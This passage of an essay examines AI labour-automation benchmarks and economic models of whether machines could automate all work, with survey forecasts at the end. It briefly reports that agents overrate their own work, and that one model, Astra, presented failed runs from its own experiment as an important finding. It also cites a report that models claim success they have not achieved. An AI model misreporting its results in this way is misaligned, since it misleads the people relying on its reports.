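| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The latest score comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also reports 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1, the model that Fable 5.2 replaced. The best score rose about sixteenfold in just over a year, mostly in the last few months.

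Better models account for only part of the rise, because the test conditions also changed. The first agents had a budget of $30 a project and, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), only an hour and little of the software they needed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor and more than 30 professional applications. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text.

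The July agents also worked in pairs. One did the project, and the other opened the files, took screenshots and criticised the result as a demanding client would. The first then revised the work until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work.

More time and software were not enough on their own. Claude Opus 4.5 already had both when it was tested, according to Brand and Burnham, and it still completed only about 4% of projects. But the critic and the larger budgets were introduced at the same time as the new models, so the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

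The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's July score as 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that American export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. The evaluators presumably finished the rest, since the later score of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240.

### Judging the work is work too

People have to judge every project, which is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent as the judge. It adjusted the agent's strictness until the agent and people passed about the same share of projects from four older models combined, roughly 3%. The agent then judged two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%.

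The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking progress. It failed at deciding whether work was good enough, because that takes many of the same skills as doing the work. One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around inside it to notice this, and AI agents are often poor at using the software needed to do that.

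On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects took people longer. Models could finish some art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game. The type of work seems to have mattered more than its length. This doesn't refute the arithmetic of long jobs, which implies that agents should fail more often at projects with more steps. A project that takes a person many hours may involve only a few steps that are difficult for a model.

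### When a 41% success rate saves money

An automation rate of 41.3% doesn't mean that a client can save 41.3% of the cost. Suppose a freelancer charges H for a project. The client could first pay A for an AI attempt and C for someone to check it, and hire the freelancer only if the attempt fails. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, the average cost is

A + C + (1 − p) × H

which is less than H only if p is greater than (A + C) / H.

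If a project costs $200, an AI attempt costs $50 and checking it costs $20 (all invented prices), trying the AI first saves money on average only when its success rate, p, is above 35%. It would raise the average cost to about $238 at Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, and lower it to about $187 at Fable 5.2's rate. At these prices, the best model went from losing the client money to saving some between July and November. A model can therefore improve for years with little effect on how people buy a certain kind of work, and then quite suddenly become worth using.

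Mazeika and colleagues measure savings by "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of a set of projects falls when each is done by the cheapest successful method. It leaves out the cost of failed attempts, so it suits a client who knows in advance which projects the AI will complete. Suppose ten projects cost $200 each and an AI succeeds at four of them for $50 each. The total falls from $2,000 to $1,400, a saving of 30%. A client who has to try the AI on all ten, at $50 each, and check each result for $20 would spend $1,900 and save only 5%.

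In these calculations, a failed attempt counts as worthless. But a freelancer could sometimes fix it for less than the full price of the job, as post-editors do with machine translations, and then a lower success rate would be enough.

### GDPval and tasks that come complete

OpenAI's test GDPval covers more of the economy. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals devised the tasks, which take seven hours on average. One is to write a price quote for a hospital supplier's customer, using a spreadsheet and international standards. Another is to turn two field investigators' notes into a report on an insurance claim.

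Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and say which they prefer, or call it a tie. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, experts had preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60% of comparisons and the professional's in 26%, and had called the other 14% ties. Much stronger models have appeared since.

Brand and Burnham compared GDPval with two other tests at that time:

| Test | Type of work | Average time for a person | Information the model gets | Best score, February 2026 |
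|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | mostly research and writing | 7 hours | only what the task needs | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | the relevant files, mixed with many others | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | mostly design, video and other visual work | 29 hours | only what the project needs | 4% |

The three scores measure different things, and APEX-Agents uses an AI to grade work against a list of facts. But all three come from the same generation of models, so any single score is a poor measure of how much paid work those models can do.

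Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on all three wouldn't show that machines could do whole jobs. Somebody has already decided what each task requires, written the instructions and collected the files, and the model gets only one attempt. Workers in ordinary jobs often have to ask what the client really wants, learn the firm's policies and respond to criticism. Brand and Burnham expect people to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking as models take over more of the execution.

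The freelance projects are more realistic because clients paid for them, but they leave out much of the freelancer's job too. The test excludes physical work, work that involves talking to clients, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Hinchcliffe (2026) warns in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that the 41.3% is not the share of the world's jobs that will disappear.

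### Epoch tries to automate itself

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, built a test from its own staff's work. The October 2026 version, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, had 11 tasks in five areas: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, researching AI data centres and planning research. Six models each got about the same background information as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

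Epoch graded the models' work against the requirements it would set for its own employees. The two top-scoring models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of these requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch considers a task safe to hand over only if a model meets all of them.

Meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't necessarily save 65% of the work, because the remaining ones may be the hardest. In one task, Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, so a manager who read only the conclusion would have been worse off than with no report.

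Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style, but it put so much information in its chart that readers would have struggled to find the point. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks where they had to pick up a style or decide what mattered.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two newest leading models and four others. None met Epoch's standard for employees.

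Eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample, and the choice of tasks favours people. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers remove each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always make the models look unready. The test is good evidence that current models can't replace Epoch's staff, but it doesn't measure how much of the staff's work the models already do.

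### Missing context and learning on the job

Models may fail at real work because they lack information about the employer. A new designer soon learns that the director hates pie charts, but nobody writes this down. Missing context could explain why models that beat professionals on GDPval haven't replaced them. It can't explain most failures on the Remote Labor Index, where the freelancers supplied all the information needed for each project and the best model still failed at 59% of the projects. It also doesn't explain why Astra misread its own experiment.

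People also improve with practice. The freelancers whose work the index uses had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, so the test compares a model's attempt at an unfamiliar project with the work of experienced specialists. A language model normally doesn't change as people use it. It can keep notes for later tasks, but it has to work out what to write down and then how to use those notes.

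Epoch AI tested this kind of learning by having models repeatedly play a complex board game called *Earthborne Rangers*. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that the models improved with experience. The models hardly experimented. Players can build 32 broad types of deck, but each model's most-used type made up between half and all of its exploratory games. The models still struggled when researchers gave them a detailed strategy guide, so poor note-taking wasn't their only problem.

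These results seem to conflict with Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, which also measures learning. Astra came out after the July results, so it may be better at learning than the models tested then. The tests also differ, since working out the rules of a small game is easier than improving a strategy over many long games, and a job usually requires both.

Results from another game suggest that models can become competent before they become expert. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra wins 98% of its runs at the easiest setting of *Slay the Spire*, a card game that the best models of six months earlier struggled to win at all. At the hardest setting it wins 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Models may therefore satisfy employers who need ordinary competence long before they match the best people.

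### Work that only looks finished

When a model judges its own work poorly, its other failures do more damage. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes an experiment in which models tried to invent a training method for AI that was as good as one people had recently published. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the models achieved at most 15% of the human method's improvement.

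Mistakes can also become harder to find as models improve. The Decoder describes a test of 91 office tasks in which weaker models missed files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. The best model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of the tasks. If one missed detail can ruin a product, as in the O-ring model, scores that give partial credit greatly overstate how often an employer could use the work unchecked.

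A model that can't reliably check its own work can replace fewer workers, even if it usually succeeds. If it gets nine reports out of ten right but can't identify the wrong one, someone has to check all ten. If checking a report takes a fifth as long as writing one, and the bad report has to be rewritten completely, the ten reports would take as much human time as writing three. That would still save a lot of time, but only if the checker knows the subject well enough to spot the bad report.

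### Cost and slow adoption

The best models are expensive by the standards of software. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on an index of difficult tests. At $40 an hour, that would pay for about 40 minutes of a person's work. This is too much to spend on answering a routine email, but very good value for a report that would take a person a day, provided the report is right. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

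Many of those tasks don't need the best model, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that AI prices for the same performance are falling faster than those of any other transformative technology in history. Models are also getting faster. OpenAI says Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on a test of using ordinary computer programs, compared with about 75 for an earlier model that scored lower. Cost therefore seems a weak explanation for why well-paid jobs survive, since a correct day's work in them is worth far more than $26.54.

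Employers also need time to change how they work. AT&T needed two to three years to prepare a single telephone exchange for machines that already worked. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, but a worker who consults a model every day is still doing the job. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, so employment figures from earlier that year reflect the decisions of firms that had only weaker models. Those figures don't measure how many people the newest models could replace.

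Freelance work may change sooner than employment. A client who buys one logo at a time can try a model on the next order without reorganising anything. A firm that replaces a staff designer with a model also has to reassign the designer's other work, such as talking to the printers, training the junior designer and checking that new logos don't look like a competitor's.

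## Whether machines for single tasks could add up to automating all work

Every project in the Remote Labor Index is a job that a person has already done. Full automation also covers work that nobody has thought of yet, so a narrow machine for every current task wouldn't be enough. Employers would be paying for new tasks by the time engineers had built all those machines, and designing machines for the new tasks is itself paid work that someone would have to do.

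A simple calculation shows how much work this would leave to people, if they do each new task until a machine is ready:

share of work left to people = share of work that is new each year × years needed to build a machine for it

If 2% of paid work consisted of new tasks each year and each machine took five years to build, people would be doing about 10% of all work at any time, plus any engineering that machines couldn't do. If each machine took six months, the share would be 1%. Faster engineering would shrink this share, but the share would reach zero only if machines could do each new task from the day it appeared.

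### Why people are not horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses, as Dorr does. The comparison is more worrying than it first seems, because demand for horses grew alongside new technology for a long time. In a passage that Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee write that the number of American horses and mules rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, while railways were replacing the stagecoach. In 1900, sixty years of evidence suggested that machines didn't reduce the demand for horses, but the internal combustion engine then did.

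Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *The race between machines and humans*, reply that automation has usually come with new and more complex tasks, in which people have a comparative advantage over machines. That is, people are better at the new tasks, relative to machines, than at the old ones. Unlike a plough horse, a farmhand replaced by a tractor could learn to repair tractors.

In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) built this into a model in which automation partly limits itself. When firms automate a task, labour becomes cheaper, which makes further automation less profitable and inventing new tasks for people more attractive. In the online shop described earlier, the packing machine was worth buying only if the wage was above $27. If order clerks who had lost their work were willing to pack boxes for $25, the shop would keep packing by hand and might start offering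 gift-wrapping.

If machine time stays cheap enough compared with wages, the balance fails and machines end up doing every task in the model. In a research brief on the paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo also concede that there is "no guarantee" that their explanation is powerful enough.

People's advantage in new tasks also depends on how quickly machines can learn them. A person can often learn to wrap gifts in an afternoon, while a narrow machine needs a new setup. If a machine could learn just as quickly, people would have an advantage only if they were better or cheaper at the task for some other reason.

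### What calculators couldn't do

Firms used to employ people to do arithmetic all day, until electronic calculators replaced them. Mazeika and colleagues point out that when those people retrained for other work, the calculators couldn't do their new jobs. The researchers expect an AI that could do all current remote work to be different, because it would probably have many of the general skills that people use to learn a new job. It could therefore take over new jobs as they arose.

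They require the AI to do all this work "without overfitting". An overfitted system has learned the examples it practised on but not the skill behind them. A hundred thousand narrow programs might do all current remote work, much as Chollet's lookup table could master a game, and then fail at the first new job. Doing all current work perfectly therefore wouldn't prove that a system could handle new work, so the testers would have to include jobs that its developers had never seen.

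Recent progress has been broad, at least for work done in text. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) examined whether models suddenly become good at a small set of tasks (a "crashing wave") or improve gradually at many tasks together (a "rising tide"). Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of models' work on over 6,000 tasks, and the results looked much more like a rising tide. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

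If that pattern continues, someone who loses one kind of text work and retrains for another will find the models improving there too. The study covers only text-based tasks that a language model can attempt, so its results don't extend to physical work such as roofing. An AI limited to computers couldn't replace someone who retrained as a roofer, though a robot with similarly broad abilities might.

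### Services that build other services

A collection of specialised systems could perhaps keep up with new work if some of them built the others. The engineer Eric Drexler called such a collection "comprehensive AI services" in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report he wrote at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

A service here is a system that does a bounded task, such as translating a document or diagnosing an illness. Developing a new service also consists of tasks, such as noticing that people want it, collecting data, designing and training a system, and checking that it works. If services took over those tasks too, they could develop a new service whenever new work appeared. In the abstract of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler describes "incremental yet potentially thorough automation of human tasks". Rohin Shah's 2019 summary of the report adds that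 automated research could make progress extremely rapid before anyone had built a single general agent.

Drexler mainly argued against the assumption that very capable AI has to be a single agent pursuing its own goals. In his account, agents are one kind of product that the services can supply. This differs from claiming that full automation needs no general intelligence, and the subtitle of his report, *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, describes the services themselves as general intelligence.

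AI companies have begun to automate AI development. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. People still do much of the difficult work. For example, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

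These figures support the idea that AI can build AI, but they are weak evidence that narrow services could do it, because the systems writing the code are broadly trained models. Drexler's report came out a year before GPT-3, and some readers took it to mean that engineers would train a separate system from scratch for each task. A company can now get many services from one model by changing its instructions.

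### Whether the collection is generally intelligent

If a new law made landlords provide someone to explain heating bills to tenants, a person could learn the job in about a week by reading the rules and talking to a few tenants. In Drexler's collection of AI services, one service might work out what a good explanation is, another might gather examples, and others would train and test a program to do the job.

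At the start, none of these services could explain a heating bill, but together they produced something that can. Nobody outside the collection had to rebuild anything, so if it could do the same for other new jobs, the collection as a whole would have general intelligence. Similarly, a car company can design and build a car even though no employee knows how to make every part.

Chollet's definition makes intelligence a matter of degree. If the collection of machines can learn to explain the bills in a week, from a few conversations with tenants, it learns about as efficiently as a person. If it needs two years and a million recorded conversations, it learns far less efficiently, and people will have to explain the bills until it has learned.

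The services in the collection also probably couldn't all be narrow. The service that works out what a new job involves would have to deal with heating bills one month and marriage counselling the next. Engineers could build a separate service for each subject, but then something would have to recognise when a job didn't belong to any existing subject. People could do this, and nearly all work might then be automated, but not all of it.

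So a collection of machines that did all work, including work that doesn't exist yet, would almost certainly have general intelligence, either in one of the machines or in the way they worked together. The exception would be an economy where work had stopped changing, because it would never need new kinds of machines.

### Ranking tasks by computation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat new work very differently from Acemoglu and Restrepo. They divide work into "atomistic" tasks, much smaller than those in official job descriptions. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides, understanding a student's question and noticing students' facial expressions.

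On this view, a new job is only a new combination of old atoms. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI models, was new, but it consists of atoms such as deciding what one wants, writing it down and judging the result. Machines that could do every atom could therefore do future jobs too, provided something could combine the atoms correctly.

Korinek and Suh rank the atoms by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little, while walking on two legs over uneven ground takes a lot, even though people find it easy. At any time, machines can do every task below a certain level, and only people can do the tasks above it. The level rises as technology improves.

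The tasks also depend on each other, so extra output from one does little to make up for a shortage of another. The table applies the basic model to invented numbers. It assumes that once the tasks can be automated, the economy has enough machinery to do three times as much work as its people. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another, is 0.5. Output and wages start at 1.

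| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.71 | 1.65 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 60% | 3.57 | 2.04 |
| 75% or more | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Wages rise at first because machines do plenty of the automated tasks, which makes human work relatively scarce. Once more than half of tasks are automated, wages fall as people crowd into the remaining ones. Above 75%, the remaining tasks can't keep everyone busy, so some people do work that machines could also do. Wages then can't exceed the cost of the machines that could replace those workers, even though nearly a quarter of tasks may still need a person.

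This example holds the amount of machinery fixed. When firms can add more, labour may become scarce again and wages may recover, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. The long-run result depends on whether the ranking of tasks has an upper limit. It might, because a human brain has finite computing power. If it does, machines eventually can do every task and wages collapse, however much people save and invest.

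If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, some work is always left. Suppose each doubling of computing power automated a tenth of the remaining tasks. After 20 doublings, about 12% of tasks would be left. Wages can then rise forever, provided the share of tasks left doesn't shrink too fast. In Korinek and Suh's model, people could also choose to reserve jobs such as priest and judge for humans, and enough of these jobs could support wages even if machines were able to do everything.

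The model has no separate measure of intelligence. It assumes that a task can be automated once enough computation is available, without anyone having to invent a method. This is a strong assumption, because the computation a task needs depends on the method. Chess programs could cut a twelve-turn search from centuries to, at best, seconds by abandoning bad moves early. The model also works equally well with one general machine or a separate machine for each atom, because it includes no cost for combining the atoms. A teacher, for example, has to follow a plan while answering questions and watching the class, and this coordination may be the hardest part to automate.

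### Bottlenecks and the value of a worker

In the model in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), the computation needed for each kind of work can fall as methods improve. Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with some finite amount of computation. AGI would make it possible to automate everything, but doing so might not be worthwhile, because computing power is limited and could be more valuable elsewhere.

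Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy and feeding people are probably bottlenecks. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics.

In his model, machines eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If machines produced all the energy and people grew all the food, more computing power would increase the supply of energy but not of food, and the shortage of food would hold back growth. The economy would do better to use some machines on farms. Comparative advantage therefore doesn't leave any essential kind of work to people alone. It may leave them some supplementary work, because the economy can grow without more of that work.

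People still earn money for work that machines could do, because they save computing power. If it takes 10 units of computing power to replace an hour of someone's work, and each unit could produce $5 worth of goods elsewhere, that hour is worth $50. People doing supplementary work that isn't worth automating earn less than it would cost to replace them. As computing power grows, total output grows but the hour is still worth $50, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

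Restrepo's figures suggest how far the economy is from that limit. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at between 10^16 and 10^18. Eight billion brains would then have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all the computers. This is a very rough comparison, since a phone can beat any human at chess with far less computing power than a brain. Computing capacity is also growing quickly, so the gap may close sooner than its size suggests.

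Restrepo finds that average wages are higher with AGI than before it, while Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse. These results are more alike than they sound, because in both models people who compete with machines end up earning the same as equivalent machinery. In the table above, the wage falls from 2.25 to 1.00, which is also what it was before any automation.

Like Korinek and Suh, Restrepo avoids the problem of new work. He starts with a complete list of useful work and assumes there will be a way to automate every item. A huge number of narrow methods would satisfy this assumption if the list already included everything anyone would ever want done. Both models are useful for working out what happens to wages if machines can do all work, but neither can show that narrow machines would be able to do all of it.

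### 2047 or 2116

Katja Grace has led a series of surveys asking AI researchers when machines will outperform people. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part in one, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated this for every *occupation*.

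The questions look almost equivalent. Both told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The combined forecasts were nevertheless about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in their earlier surveys:

| Year of survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
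|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, unless an occupation includes something that isn't a task. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations, but they suggest several possibilities. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The most plausible explanation seems to be that thinking about a real surgeon reminds people of parts of the job that they overlook when they read "every task".

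Some respondents may also have answered as if the question were about adoption, despite the instructions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this mistake when it describes the forecast for occupations as requiring "economic deployment". Also, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This difference could explain a 70-year gap only if many respondents expected a disaster.

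Small changes in wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey. When respondents gave the year by which machines would have a given chance of doing every task, the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years. When they instead gave the chance for specific years, it reached 50% after 34 years. The survey used both formats for tasks and occupations, so this doesn't explain the gap between those forecasts, but it is a good reason not to take the exact dates seriously.

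The gap is also poor evidence that researchers doubt narrow machines could together achieve full automation, because neither question required a single general machine. The definition for occupations required only that, for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do it, which would allow a different machine for each.

These forecasts are now mostly of historical interest. In 2023, the researchers gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, but it took about three. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared more recent forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that AI experts had underestimated progress and that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated it most. The researchers may not have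 been as wrong about surgeons as they were about mathematics, but their later dates deserve less trust than they did in 2023.

No newer published survey seems to ask both questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists the results of a 2024 survey as "coming soon", and in early 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. Another survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, included economists, employees of AI companies and superforecasters. Most of the experts expected significant AI progress but no economic transformation in the near term, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026).

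Other surveys set aside the problem of new tasks by asking about shares of existing work. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecasts were a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of the tasks people were then paid to do within 25 years, and 99% within 50 years. The respondents therefore expected going from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%.

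*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of Anthropic's staff thought AI could do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of American workers thought so about their own jobs. Anthropic's staff know the models better than most people, but they also have more reason to be optimistic about them. Because the question was about *current* work, someone could expect AI to do nearly all of it by 2030 and still expect to have a job, doing tasks that don't exist yet.
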